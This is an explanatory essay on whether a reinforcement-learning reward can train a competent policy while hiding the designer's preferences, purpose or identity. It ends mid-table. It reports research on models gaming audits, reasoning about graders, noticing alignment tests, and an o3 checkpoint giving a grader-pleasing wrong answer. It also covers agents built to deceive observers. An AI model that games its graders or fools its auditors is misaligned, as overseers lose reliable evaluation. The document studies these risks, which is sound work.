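# Hiding a reward designer's intent while training a competent policy

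## What hiding a designer's intent means, and why anyone would try

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. The designer is the person or group who decides what earns a high score. Hiding the designer's intent means training the program to be competent while preventing it from learning some fact about the designer, such as what they prefer, why they prefer it, or who they are. These aims seem to conflict, since the scores exist to steer the program towards what the designer wants.

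### Rewards and policies

A standard textbook example is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. At each moment the robot is in some state (battery high or battery low) and takes an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step. Here, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for running its battery flat and having to be rescued. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward over the long run.

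"The long run" needs a convention, because a task may go on indefinitely. The usual one is discounting: the designer picks a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the robot maximises the expected value of

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $R_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a can on the next step counts in full and a can ten steps from now counts about 0.39. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts.

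Even this small rule reveals a fair amount. Anyone who reads it can work out that the designer would accept one rescue for four extra cans but not for two, and $\gamma$ shows how patient the designer is. This is deliberate. Textbooks usually advise concentrating the designer's intent in the reward, by specifying what to achieve and leaving the learner to find out how. For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that also earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

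The reward signal is what the learner receives, and a designer with a detailed reward function can send a blurred or cut-down version of it. Most of the room for hiding intent comes from the difference between the two. For language models, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a process in which people annotate examples, engineers train a reward model on the annotations, and the reward model scores the language model during further training. The "designer" in that case is a company plus a crowd of raters, and the reward function is itself a statistical estimate of what the raters like.

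### Counting what a reward gives away

Counting is easier with a simpler example than the can robot. A program must choose one of eight circuit layouts for a chip. The designer wants one of them, and the learner starts with no idea which, so each has probability 1/8.

Entropy is the measure of that kind of uncertainty. For a quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

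and here eight equal terms of $\tfrac{1}{8}\times 3$ add up to 3 bits. Three is also the number of yes-or-no questions, each halving the field, that would pin the layout down. A learner with only two candidates left has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a learner that is certain has none.

Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty that a message removes, on average:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

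where the last term is the average entropy that remains after the message $Y$ arrives. Suppose the learner tries layout 1 and receives a 1 if it is the one the designer wants and a 0 if it isn't. With probability 1/8 the reward is 1 and no uncertainty remains. With probability 7/8 the reward is 0, seven layouts stay in play, and the learner still has $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits to go. The average remainder is $\tfrac{7}{8}\times 2.81 \approx 2.46$ bits, so this single trial leaks about 0.54 bits. (Leakage always means this quantity: the mutual information, in bits, between a fact about the designer and what the learner receives.) The average covers a wide spread. A failed try removes about 0.19 bits and a lucky one removes all three.

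All of this concerns one fact, which layout the designer ranks highest, but a reward can reveal others. One is the purpose behind that preference. If the designer wants layout 5 because it draws the least power, the ranking of the eight layouts could be identical whether it is meant for a hearing aid or for a tracking tag that has to run for a year on one battery. The reward may also carry traces of who the designer is, such as scores that always end in 0 or 5, or a small penalty for crossed wires that only one firm's engineers include.

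The designer's ranking, purpose and identity can leak separately. A learner that discovers the ranking learns nothing about the purpose if makers of hearing aids and makers of tracking tags want layout 5 equally often, but it can identify the purpose if only the tag makers ever want that layout. A designer whose scores always end in 0 or 5 could rescale them to remove that identifying pattern without changing the ranking. Whether the reward reveals the designer's intent therefore depends on which of these facts "intent" refers to and what the learner believed beforehand.

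### Hiding from an observer is a different problem

Most published work on keeping rewards private aims to hide them from an observer rather than from the learner. The observer is a third party who watches the trained system act and tries to infer its reward, using inverse reinforcement learning to work back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) describe a user who writes a reward function, an algorithm that learns a policy from it, and an observer who reconstructs the reward by watching the policy. In one of their examples, poachers can work out where the animals are by watching where forest rangers patrol.

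The usual defence in this literature is misleading behaviour. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, imagine an escort driver in Paris with three possible destinations, who takes a route that makes some progress towards all of them. When they tested their methods on 69 people who knew that deception was possible, the participants identified the true goal less reliably than they did with an honest agent, though the goal became clearer as the journey went on. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) has a radar give up a little performance so that an adversary cannot easily estimate its objective and jam the radar. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) develops methods for steering an adversary towards any wrong conclusion,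 towards one chosen wrong conclusion, or into confusion between two objectives, and bounds the reward lost to each deception.

Acting more randomly does little to hide the reward. An older method makes the agent behave as randomly as it can while still earning some minimum reward. Chirra and colleagues proved that if an observer knows exactly how often this agent takes each action in each state, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward that ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true reward does. This holds for any minimum above what pure chance would earn. Their own method makes the agent detour along poor routes so that the observer mistakes them for valuable ones.

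In all these cases the learner has the information being hidden. The rangers' planning program, for example, uses the full reward to work out how to mislead the poachers. Hiding intent from the learner is a stricter requirement, because the program has to acquire the skill without that information. It also hides the intent from an observer who sees only the behaviour, since the behaviour can't reveal what never reached the learner. Hiding intent from observers doesn't guarantee the reverse, because the learner may still have received everything. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that different rewards can produce indistinguishable behaviour yet lead to quite different responses once the other players change their policies. This limits what an observer can conclude from watching, but not what the learner has picked up.

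### Why keep anything from your own program?

The fullest case for hiding a designer's intent from the program being trained comes from AI safety research. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for caution about giving very capable AI systems human models. A human model, in their sense, is a model of the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving of whatever looks good in the time available. They distinguish these procedures from what people actually want on reflection.

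Their main worry is about audits. Imagine a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its owners first audit it by running it on made-up city data, and the results seem sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. If the system knows a great deal about transit and very little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may look good because looking good is part of what the system optimised. The mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement is then higher, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, so that the better the score, the less it shows about the student's knowledge of the subject.

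The same thing can happen with circuit layouts. Suppose the engineer who checks the program's choice looks only at the top layer of the chip. A learner with that information can satisfy her with a layout whose faults are all in the lower layers. A learner that has received only measured power draw might produce such a layout by accident, but it has no way to aim for one.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that keeping human models out does not eliminate the problem. Engineers who reject a flawed design and then debug the system until it produces an acceptable one are selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system, while a system with a human model can optimise against its auditors on every run. That seems plausible, but they argue from intuition and offer no measurement.

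Bugs are their other large concern. Suppose the theory behind a system is sound and somebody implements it wrongly. Errors that depend on information about human preferences look worse than errors that don't. Their toy example is a flipped sign: a puzzle-solving system with its objective reversed is a nuisance, and a system that accurately encodes what people care about, with its objective reversed, is a catastrophe. A good psychological model of people also makes it easier to manipulate them or to slip past their security. And if a system correctly cares about human values, then outsiders who want something from it can threaten those values. (They add two more speculative risks. A detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that models agents might end up containing one, though they think the increase in that last risk is small.)

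These reasons don't apply equally to all the facts a reward can reveal. The audit argument concerns how the designer judges, which belongs with her identity and habits. Learning that she wants layout 5 doesn't help a program fool her. The flipped-sign argument does concern her ranking, but inverting a ranking of circuit layouts produces a bad chip and not much else. Inversion becomes frightening only when the ranking is over things people care about deeply. So someone convinced by Kumar and Garrabrant has a strong reason to hide who the designer is and how she evaluates things, some reason to hide her purpose, and, in a technical task like this one, little reason to hide which layout she prefers.

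They don't claim that complete separation is possible. Even tasks that look independent of people, they write, "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations." A transit system is for people to ride on, so it is hard to specify one without modelling riders. Abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them, especially if the setter has tuned them to stand in for some more human problem. The eight layouts carry such information too, because engineers drew them up for a device that somebody wanted. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, later replied that any system people find useful needs some information about their preferences. One of their practical suggestions was to train in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Large language models are very far from that suggestion, since they start from enormous quantities of human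 text.

### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, considered a narrower use of the idea in a June 2021 post titled *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He considered a system that people train to answer questions, intending it to answer honestly. A policy of predicting what a human would say and saying that scores just as well in training, and it may be easier to learn. If the system had too little information about humans to predict them, honest answering might be the only policy left for it to learn.

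He mostly argued against it. The environment will leak some information about people anyway, because anyone who studies human artefacts can infer a lot about how their makers think. This information may not be useful for answering honestly, but it is useful for predicting humans, so training could produce a policy between the two that exploits it. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but it made him uncomfortable.

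He worries more about a different route to the same failure, because hiding can't block it. The system might use its observations to learn a translation from its own model of the world into the humans' model, and the training answers are already informative enough for that. Those answers can't be withheld from the system, because it is trained on them. The same is true of a reward, so this is the most important objection for a designer who hopes to keep a ranking secret.

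Christiano's broadest objection is that the scheme is security through obscurity. Safety would depend on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from a system that keeps getting more sophisticated. He contrasts this with cryptography, where the method is public and the defender relies on a secret key or on having more computing power than the attacker. He has sometimes hoped for something like that computing advantage in AI training, with additional machine learning systems making the process too complex for the learner to reason about easily. He concedes that hiding breaks the particular arguments he had given, in two recent posts, for thinking the problem hard. He could imagine returning to the idea if everything else failed, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet."

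The discussion under the post also raised a measurement problem. The natural way to check that a model lacks some information is to train an adversary, a second program that tries to extract the information from the model's internal states. This test is meaningful only if the adversary doesn't already have the information. That is easy to arrange with the eight layouts, because the designer can repeatedly draw a target at random, train the model, and see how well the adversary guesses the target. One can estimate leakage about a layout, or about which of several designers wrote the reward. But leakage about "what humans are like" is hard even to define, because nobody can rerun training in worlds where humans are different.

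Removing information from the reward signal, instead of hoping that the learner overlooks it, partly answers the worry about obscurity. Noise adds random error to the reward, so any single value is weak evidence about the rule behind it. Coarsening replaces a detailed reward with one that has fewer possible values, such as pass or fail. Differential privacy guarantees that neighbouring inputs, such as two sets of ratings that differ in one person's answers, produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. Even a cleverer learner cannot recover the removed information from the signal, although it may still have that information from another source. Differential privacy's guarantee also covers only the inputs that count as neighbours. Chirra and colleagues raise this same objection in the case of an observer, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still share the ordering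 of policies that the designer wanted to protect.

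## The argument that a useful reward must reveal preferences

In his 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Rohin Shah argues informally that nobody can build a very useful system that is ignorant of what people want. He starts from the huge space of things an AI system could do or aim at. Picking out the behaviour people want takes information, and each bit halves the space. A very useful system must therefore have received many bits about what people want and interpreted them correctly. Such a system understands people well enough to model them, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid. Withholding the bits limits how useful the system can be.

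Shah counts many things as bits of information about human preferences. The rule "Other things equal, prefer plans with little impact" supplies a few bits, and the state of the world supplies more, since a well-kept garden is evidence that somebody doesn't want it trampled. He also allows that the resulting model of people might be implicit.

He was writing about people in general. For one designer and one reward, the argument needs three premises:

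1. Designers could have wanted different things, and the training has to work for whichever designer is using it.
2. Whatever the learner finds out about the designer's wants, it finds out from the reward.
3. A system that reliably does what the designer wants knows what the designer wants.

If all three premises hold, a reward good enough to train on reveals the designer's preferences to the learner. When designers have different preferences and the reward is the learner's only source of information about them, we can use information theory to calculate exactly how much of that information the reward must carry, but no theorem settles what it means for the learner to "know" the preferences.

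### From designer to policy

Take the eight circuit layouts again. Write $W$ for the layout the designer wants, $S$ for the whole record of what the learner tried and what rewards came back, and $\hat W$ for the layout that the finished policy picks. If the reward is the learner's only source, these form a chain:

$$W \to S \to \hat W$$

In such a chain, the policy's choice depends on the designer's preference only through the record. Neither more computation on the record nor random coin flips can give the learner new information about the designer.

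The data processing inequality is the theorem that later links in a chain can lose information about the first link but never gain any:

$$I(W;\hat W) \le I(W;S).$$

The proof is short. The information that $S$ and $\hat W$ jointly carry about $W$ splits up in two ways,

$$I(W;S,\hat W) = I(W;S) + I(W;\hat W \mid S) = I(W;\hat W) + I(W;S \mid \hat W).$$

In a chain, $\hat W$ adds no information about $W$ beyond what $S$ provides, so $I(W;\hat W \mid S)$ is zero. The last term is a mutual information and can't be negative, so the inequality follows. A better learner can extract more of the record's information about $W$, but no more than the record contains.

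Fano's inequality gives the other half, which is how much information a good policy must carry. Let $e$ be the probability that the policy picks the wrong layout out of $m$. Imagine somebody who sees the pick and wants to work out what the designer really wanted. They could begin by asking whether the pick is right, and the answer is worth at most

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. If the pick is right, they are finished. If it is wrong, $m-1$ layouts remain, and sorting those out takes at most $\log_2(m-1)$ more bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the pick is therefore at most $h(e) + e\log_2(m-1)$. When all $m$ layouts start out equally likely, the two inequalities together give

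$$I(W;S) \ge \log_2 m - h(e) - e\log_2(m-1).$$

Suppose the designer tolerates the wrong layout 10% of the time. Then $h(0.1)$ is about 0.469 and $0.1 \times \log_2 7$ is about 0.281, so the signal must carry at least $3 - 0.469 - 0.281 = 2.25$ bits.

A message hits this floor exactly if it names the wanted layout nine times in ten and otherwise names one of the other seven at random. Ordinary trial and error reveals more than necessary. A learner that tries up to six different layouts, gets a pass or fail for each, and guesses between the last two if all six fail will be right 87.5% of the time. It learns 2.75 bits on average, while the floor for that error rate is only about 2.11.

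By the same formula, a designer who leaks at most 1 bit gets a program that is wrong at least 37% of the time. At a 10% error rate, the minimum leak rises to about 8.5 bits with a thousand layouts and about 17.5 bits with a million. Shah's intuition holds up well here, since a designer with more layouts to choose from must reveal more.

The error rate is an average over designers. A program with layout 5 built in reveals nothing and serves the one designer in eight who wants layout 5, but it fails the other seven. The 2.25 bits measure only information about which layout the designer wants. If her purpose affects the reward only through that layout, then by the data processing inequality the reward can reveal no more about her purpose than the layout does.

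### When every designer wants the same thing

The mutual information between the reward and what the designer wants, $W$, can't exceed the entropy $H(W)$. If every designer the learner could plausibly be working for wants the same outcome, then $H(W) = 0$, and the learner can't discover anything about $W$ from the reward, however detailed the reward is.

Formal proof is the clearest example. A program writes a proof of a given theorem in the language of Lean, a proof assistant, and gets a reward of 1 if Lean's checker accepts it. Hardly any strings of symbols are valid proofs, so picking one out may take thousands of bits in Shah's sense. Yet any designer who wanted that theorem proved would have sent the same rewards. Shah's bits, which measure how far the wanted behaviour narrows the space of possible behaviours, can therefore differ greatly from leakage, which measures how far the reward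 narrows the space of possible designers.

In a sense, the reward doesn't supply information about the answer either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that when a maths problem has a single right answer, the entropy of the answer given the question is already zero. The learner has the information but lacks the ability to extract it, so a correct-answer reward saves it computation.

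Real proof tasks are a little messier because somebody has to choose the theorem and state it formally. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders, points out that Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. The survey cites an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous and unprovable statements. Two designers who want the same theorem may therefore send different rewards.

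Checkers for ordinary maths answers vary more. A string-matching checker may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the correct answer. A learner whose 0.5 is repeatedly rejected learns how the designer's software behaves without learning what she wants.

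Jobs like writing jokes are at the other extreme, where designers agree on very little and the reward has to specify nearly everything. Shah thinks it is worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, for the related reason that physics and engineering need less modelling of people.

### What the learner already has

Suppose the task description gives the size of the chip's package, and only layouts 2 and 5 fit. The learner then starts with 1 bit of uncertainty instead of 3. With two candidates the last term of the formula vanishes, because $\log_2 1 = 0$, and a 10% error rate needs only $1 - 0.469 = 0.53$ bits from the reward. In general, if $X$ is everything the learner has apart from the reward, and $X$ leaves $m$ candidates open, the reward has to supply at least

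$$H(W \mid X) - h(e) - e\log_2(m-1)$$

bits on top of $X$.

This helps a designer less than it seems to, because leakage covers everything the learner receives, including the 2 bits revealed by the description. Those bits give away no secret if the package size is public knowledge, but if the designer wrote the description around her own wishes, she has only moved the leak into the description.

Language models are the extreme case, because they begin reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of text. The most striking evidence of how much they have already learned comes from experiments with rewards that should be useless.

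### Training on coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialised in mathematics, to solve maths problems. They changed only one thing between copies, the rule for which answers earned a reward of 1. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems.

| Reward | Answers that earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
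|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Answers matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, on a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels still carry a little information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the correct answer, so rewarding a match mostly rewards sound reasoning. Coin flips carry no information about correctness, yet on AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are too recent for any of the models to have seen, correct rewards clearly did best, and the others ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Models from the Llama and OLMo families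 mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward was spurious.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the model could already do much of this but didn't do it consistently. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. With random rewards, the share rose to as much as 95.6%. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any reward.

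Shao and colleagues argue that coin-flip rewards make a model write more code because the training algorithm, GRPO, has a clipping rule that favours whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group average, so without clipping, random rewards should push in no direction on average. Clipping limits how much one update can reinforce any word, in proportion to the word's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a word at probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a word at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady gains went away, and individual runs drifted up or down by chance.

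Other researchers dispute nearly every part of this. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which rewarded only wrong answers, quickly damaged the model. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the test's format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object to the baselines, arguing that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the untrained model given a few worked examples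 in its prompt.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines where memorised answers are stored inside the model, and traces the gains to particular layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. Its test cases are questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which it treats as leaked. This assumes much of the conclusion, because a question the model had newly learned to solve would meet the same criterion.

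Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both camps. They bound the clipping effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, where contamination is a less likely explanation. They argue that random rewards do little harm to a fairly accurate model, and may help it, because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did damage.

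The most informative of these experiments is a recent one by Mao and colleagues, who tested saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with a public training history, on synthetic arithmetic. At the end of general pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Correct rewards then added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After a little more training on more specialised text, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though half of the eight runs produced nearly all of that gain. The effect was also fragile. Across twelve later checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that same gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. This result conflicts less with Wu and colleagues' findings than it appears to, since they also saw instability.

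Mao and colleagues prove that coin flips made independently of everything else carry no information about which answers are correct. To find the source of the improvement, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. The 68.5% slightly overstates the improvement, because picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers and can add up to 5 bits of information about them.

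So a language model can get some of what it needs for a task from sources other than the reward. The data processing inequality still holds, because pretraining text and the prompt reach the policy from outside the chain that runs from designer to reward to policy. But the skill here is arithmetic, about which designers don't differ. A learner facing the eight layouts with a coin-flip reward and no other clue would have exactly a one-in-eight chance of picking the right one, however long it trained.

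### Encoding a preference and knowing whose it is

If a policy always outputs layout 5, someone who knew how the training worked could infer from it what the designer wanted. But the policy itself need not contain any representation of a designer or of wanting. Similarly, a locksmith can take a lock apart and cut a key that fits, but it would be odd to say that the lock knows anything.

Mutual information doesn't distinguish between encoding a preference and knowing it, because it measures correlations and not what a system can do with them. A system that knows a preference can use it for new tasks, such as answering a question about what the designer wants or predicting which of two unfamiliar layouts she would choose. If it also knows whose preference it is, it can draw on whatever else it knows about her, including what she tends not to check. Shah allows for implicit models, which includes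 mere encoding. That seems too broad for the worry about audits, which depends on the system having a model of the designer that it can use.

The gap between encoding and knowing is wide for a small policy but may be narrow for a large language model, because the model already has concepts of preferences, people and companies. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour in words, but the models could describe it when asked about themselves afterwards, for example by saying that their code was insecure. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports a compatible result. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions shifted when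 researchers changed the behaviour.

These results suggest that a model can describe a disposition it acquired in training. But they don't involve a designer, and the output "I take risks" doesn't indicate that anyone wanted the model to take risks.

Studies from 2026 come closer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, followed the company's o3 model through a stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were scored, and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader. In alignment tests, it remarked that its alignment was being tested in 2% of cases at first and 20.6% later. It was much worse at working out who was testing it. Across five of these tests, it used the name "Redwood", after the safety organisation Redwood Research,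 more often than "OpenAI", and it seemed to apply the name to almost anything connected with AI safety.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of Python loop and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents say the reverse. If each copy then writes the style its supposed grader rewards, the belief about the grader caused the difference. This gap between the copies grew from early to late checkpoints of an o3 training run, while the gaps for pairs of other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed close to zero. A late checkpoint's honesty also depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a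 simpler demonstration, the researchers asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, with a note in view indicating that the grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

A policy that merely encoded a preference wouldn't respond like this. The late checkpoints could represent what a grader wants, distinguish it from what a user or developer wants, and act on it. But the beliefs came from documents, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can work out a particular designer's wishes from her rewards alone. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong post, objects to treating thoughts about graders as a special category. Any capable language model weighs hypotheses about where its input came from, and a grader is one possible source. If this is right, working out who set the task is ordinary inference, which models are getting better at, and that is a problem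 for a designer who relies on a policy encoding her preferences without knowing them.

### The version that survives

The argument, amended to meet these objections, covers only the part of a designer's wants that the learner couldn't have worked out from its other information $X$. If a training method is to serve any designer who uses it, with error rate $e$, its reward has to carry at least $H(W \mid X) - h(e) - e\log_2(m-1)$ bits about the outcome $W$ she wants. This minimum is 2.25 bits for the circuit designer if the learner has no other information, 0.53 bits if the package size has already ruled out six layouts, and zero for someone who wants a valid proof of a stated theorem.

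This version of the argument drops the claim that the learner must know what the designer wants. The finished policy must still contain that information. Whether it can use the information, or connect it with a person, depends on the kind of system it is. A lookup table can do neither, but it would be rash to assume the same of a frontier language model in 2026.

The bound is also a minimum, and it covers only the outcome the designer wants. It doesn't require the reward to reveal her reasons, her identity or the size of her bonuses for getting close, though most real rewards reveal some of that anyway.

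## Which parts of a reward the task needs

Two rewards can lead a learner to the same best policy and still differ in nearly every number, and those differences can reveal who wrote each reward. To remove them, a designer has to know which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The learner gets reward $R(s,a,s')$ when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in state $s'$. The simplest harmless change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Rewards of 10 for each can and −30 for each rescue produce the same ranking of policies as rewards of 1 and −3.

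Potential shaping is less obvious. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. To each step's reward she adds the discounted potential of the state the learner enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run that visits $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the additions cancel in pairs:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

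Every run from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and no policy gains on any other.

One example is a chain of three states, the start, the middle and the end, with a discount of 0.9. From the start, a program can advance to the middle and then to the end, or quit, which takes it straight to the end for a reward of 0.7. One designer, Ana, gives a reward of 0 for the first step of the advance and 1 for the second. Another, Ben, adds shaping to Ana's reward, with potentials of 0, 1 and 0 for the three states in order. His reward is $0 + 0.9\times 1 - 0 = 0.9$ for the first step and $1 + 0.9\times 0 - 1 = 0$ for the second. Quitting still earns 0.7, because the start and the end both have potential 0. Advancing from the start returns $0 + 0.9\times 1 = 0.9$ under Ana's reward and $0.9 + 0.9\times 0 = 0.9$ under Ben's, so it beats quitting under both.

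Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies regardless of the environment's dynamics (the probability that an action leads to each next state). Without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that other bonuses will do the same, and they traced some well-known bugs to such bonuses. For example, if a learner gets a bonus for entering a state and no matching penalty for leaving it, it can collect the bonus repeatedly by going in and out.

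Adding the same number to every reward is a special case of shaping in a task that never ends, so it doesn't change the best policy. If the task can end, shaping requires the final state to have potential 0, so adding a constant no longer qualifies and can change the best policy. For example, if Ana subtracts 1 from every reward, advancing returns −1 and quitting returns −0.3, so the program should now quit.

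A third kind of change exploits chance. Suppose the can robot has one outing left today, and searching leaves its battery high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. One designer pays 1 for the search either way. Another pays 0.75 if the battery stays high and 2 if it runs low, which averages $0.8\times 0.75 + 0.2\times 2 = 1$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this redistribution over next states. It allows any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state,

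$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R'(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R(s,a,s')],$$

where the average runs over the states the action might lead to. It also lets the designer write anything at all for steps that can never happen.

### Two places to draw the line

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

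The best policy alone leaves more freedom. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of changes that preserve it, which they call optimality-preserving transformations. The designer picks any new value $\Psi(s)$ for each state, then chooses the new rewards so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was a best action in $s$ under the old reward. In words, each best action delivers the state's new value in full and every other action falls short. In the chain, she might pick 5 for the start, 2 for the middle and 0 for the end. The second step must then pay 2, the first must pay $5 - 0.9\times 2 = 3.2$, and quitting can pay anything below 5.

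The theorem is that two rewards share all their best policies if and only if a transformation of this kind connects them. Given such a transformation, the condition makes $\Psi(s)$ the highest return available from $s$ under the new reward, and the actions that reach it are the ones that were best under the old reward. Conversely, if two rewards have the same best policies, setting $\Psi(s)$ to the highest return from $s$ under the second reward gives a transformation that connects them.

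For a given environment and discount, a reward's task content is the set of all rewards with the same best policies. Its incidental content is whatever distinguishes it from the other rewards in that set.

A designer could also preserve the ordering of all policies, which keeps much more information about the reward than preserving only the best choice. Naming the best of eight circuit layouts takes 3 bits, while a full ranking with no ties takes $\log_2 8! \approx 15.3$ bits. The ordering of policies reveals even more than that ranking, because some policies choose at random. If layout 5 scores 10, layout 2 scores 9 and layout 7 scores 0, always choosing layout 2 beats a coin toss between 5 and 7. If layout 2 scores only 1, the coin toss wins. This change reorders the policies without reordering the layouts, so the ordering of policies reveals the relative sizes of the gaps between layouts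 as well as their ranks.

A designer may still have practical reasons to want the whole ordering of policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that real training often stops short of the best policy, so a designer may care how the reward ranks the other policies that training might produce.

### Replacing a reward with a standard one

Equivalent rewards train a policy towards the same result, so designers could agree on one of them and always send it. The learner would then receive the same numbers from every designer.

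Skalse and Abate give a recipe for the finer sets, which preserve the whole ordering of policies. Choose any policy $\pi$, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ for a program that follows it. The standard reward is

$$\bar R(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')] - V^\pi(s).$$

This measures how much better or worse it is to take $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ throughout. The recipe shapes the reward, using $\pi$'s own values as the potentials, and then averages over next states. Neither step can change which policy is best.

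Let $\pi$ be the policy that always advances along the chain. Its values at the start, middle and end are 0.9, 1 and 0 under Ana's reward, and 0.9, 0 and 0 under Ben's.

| Step | Ana pays | Ben pays | Ana, standardised | Ben, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start to end (quit) | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

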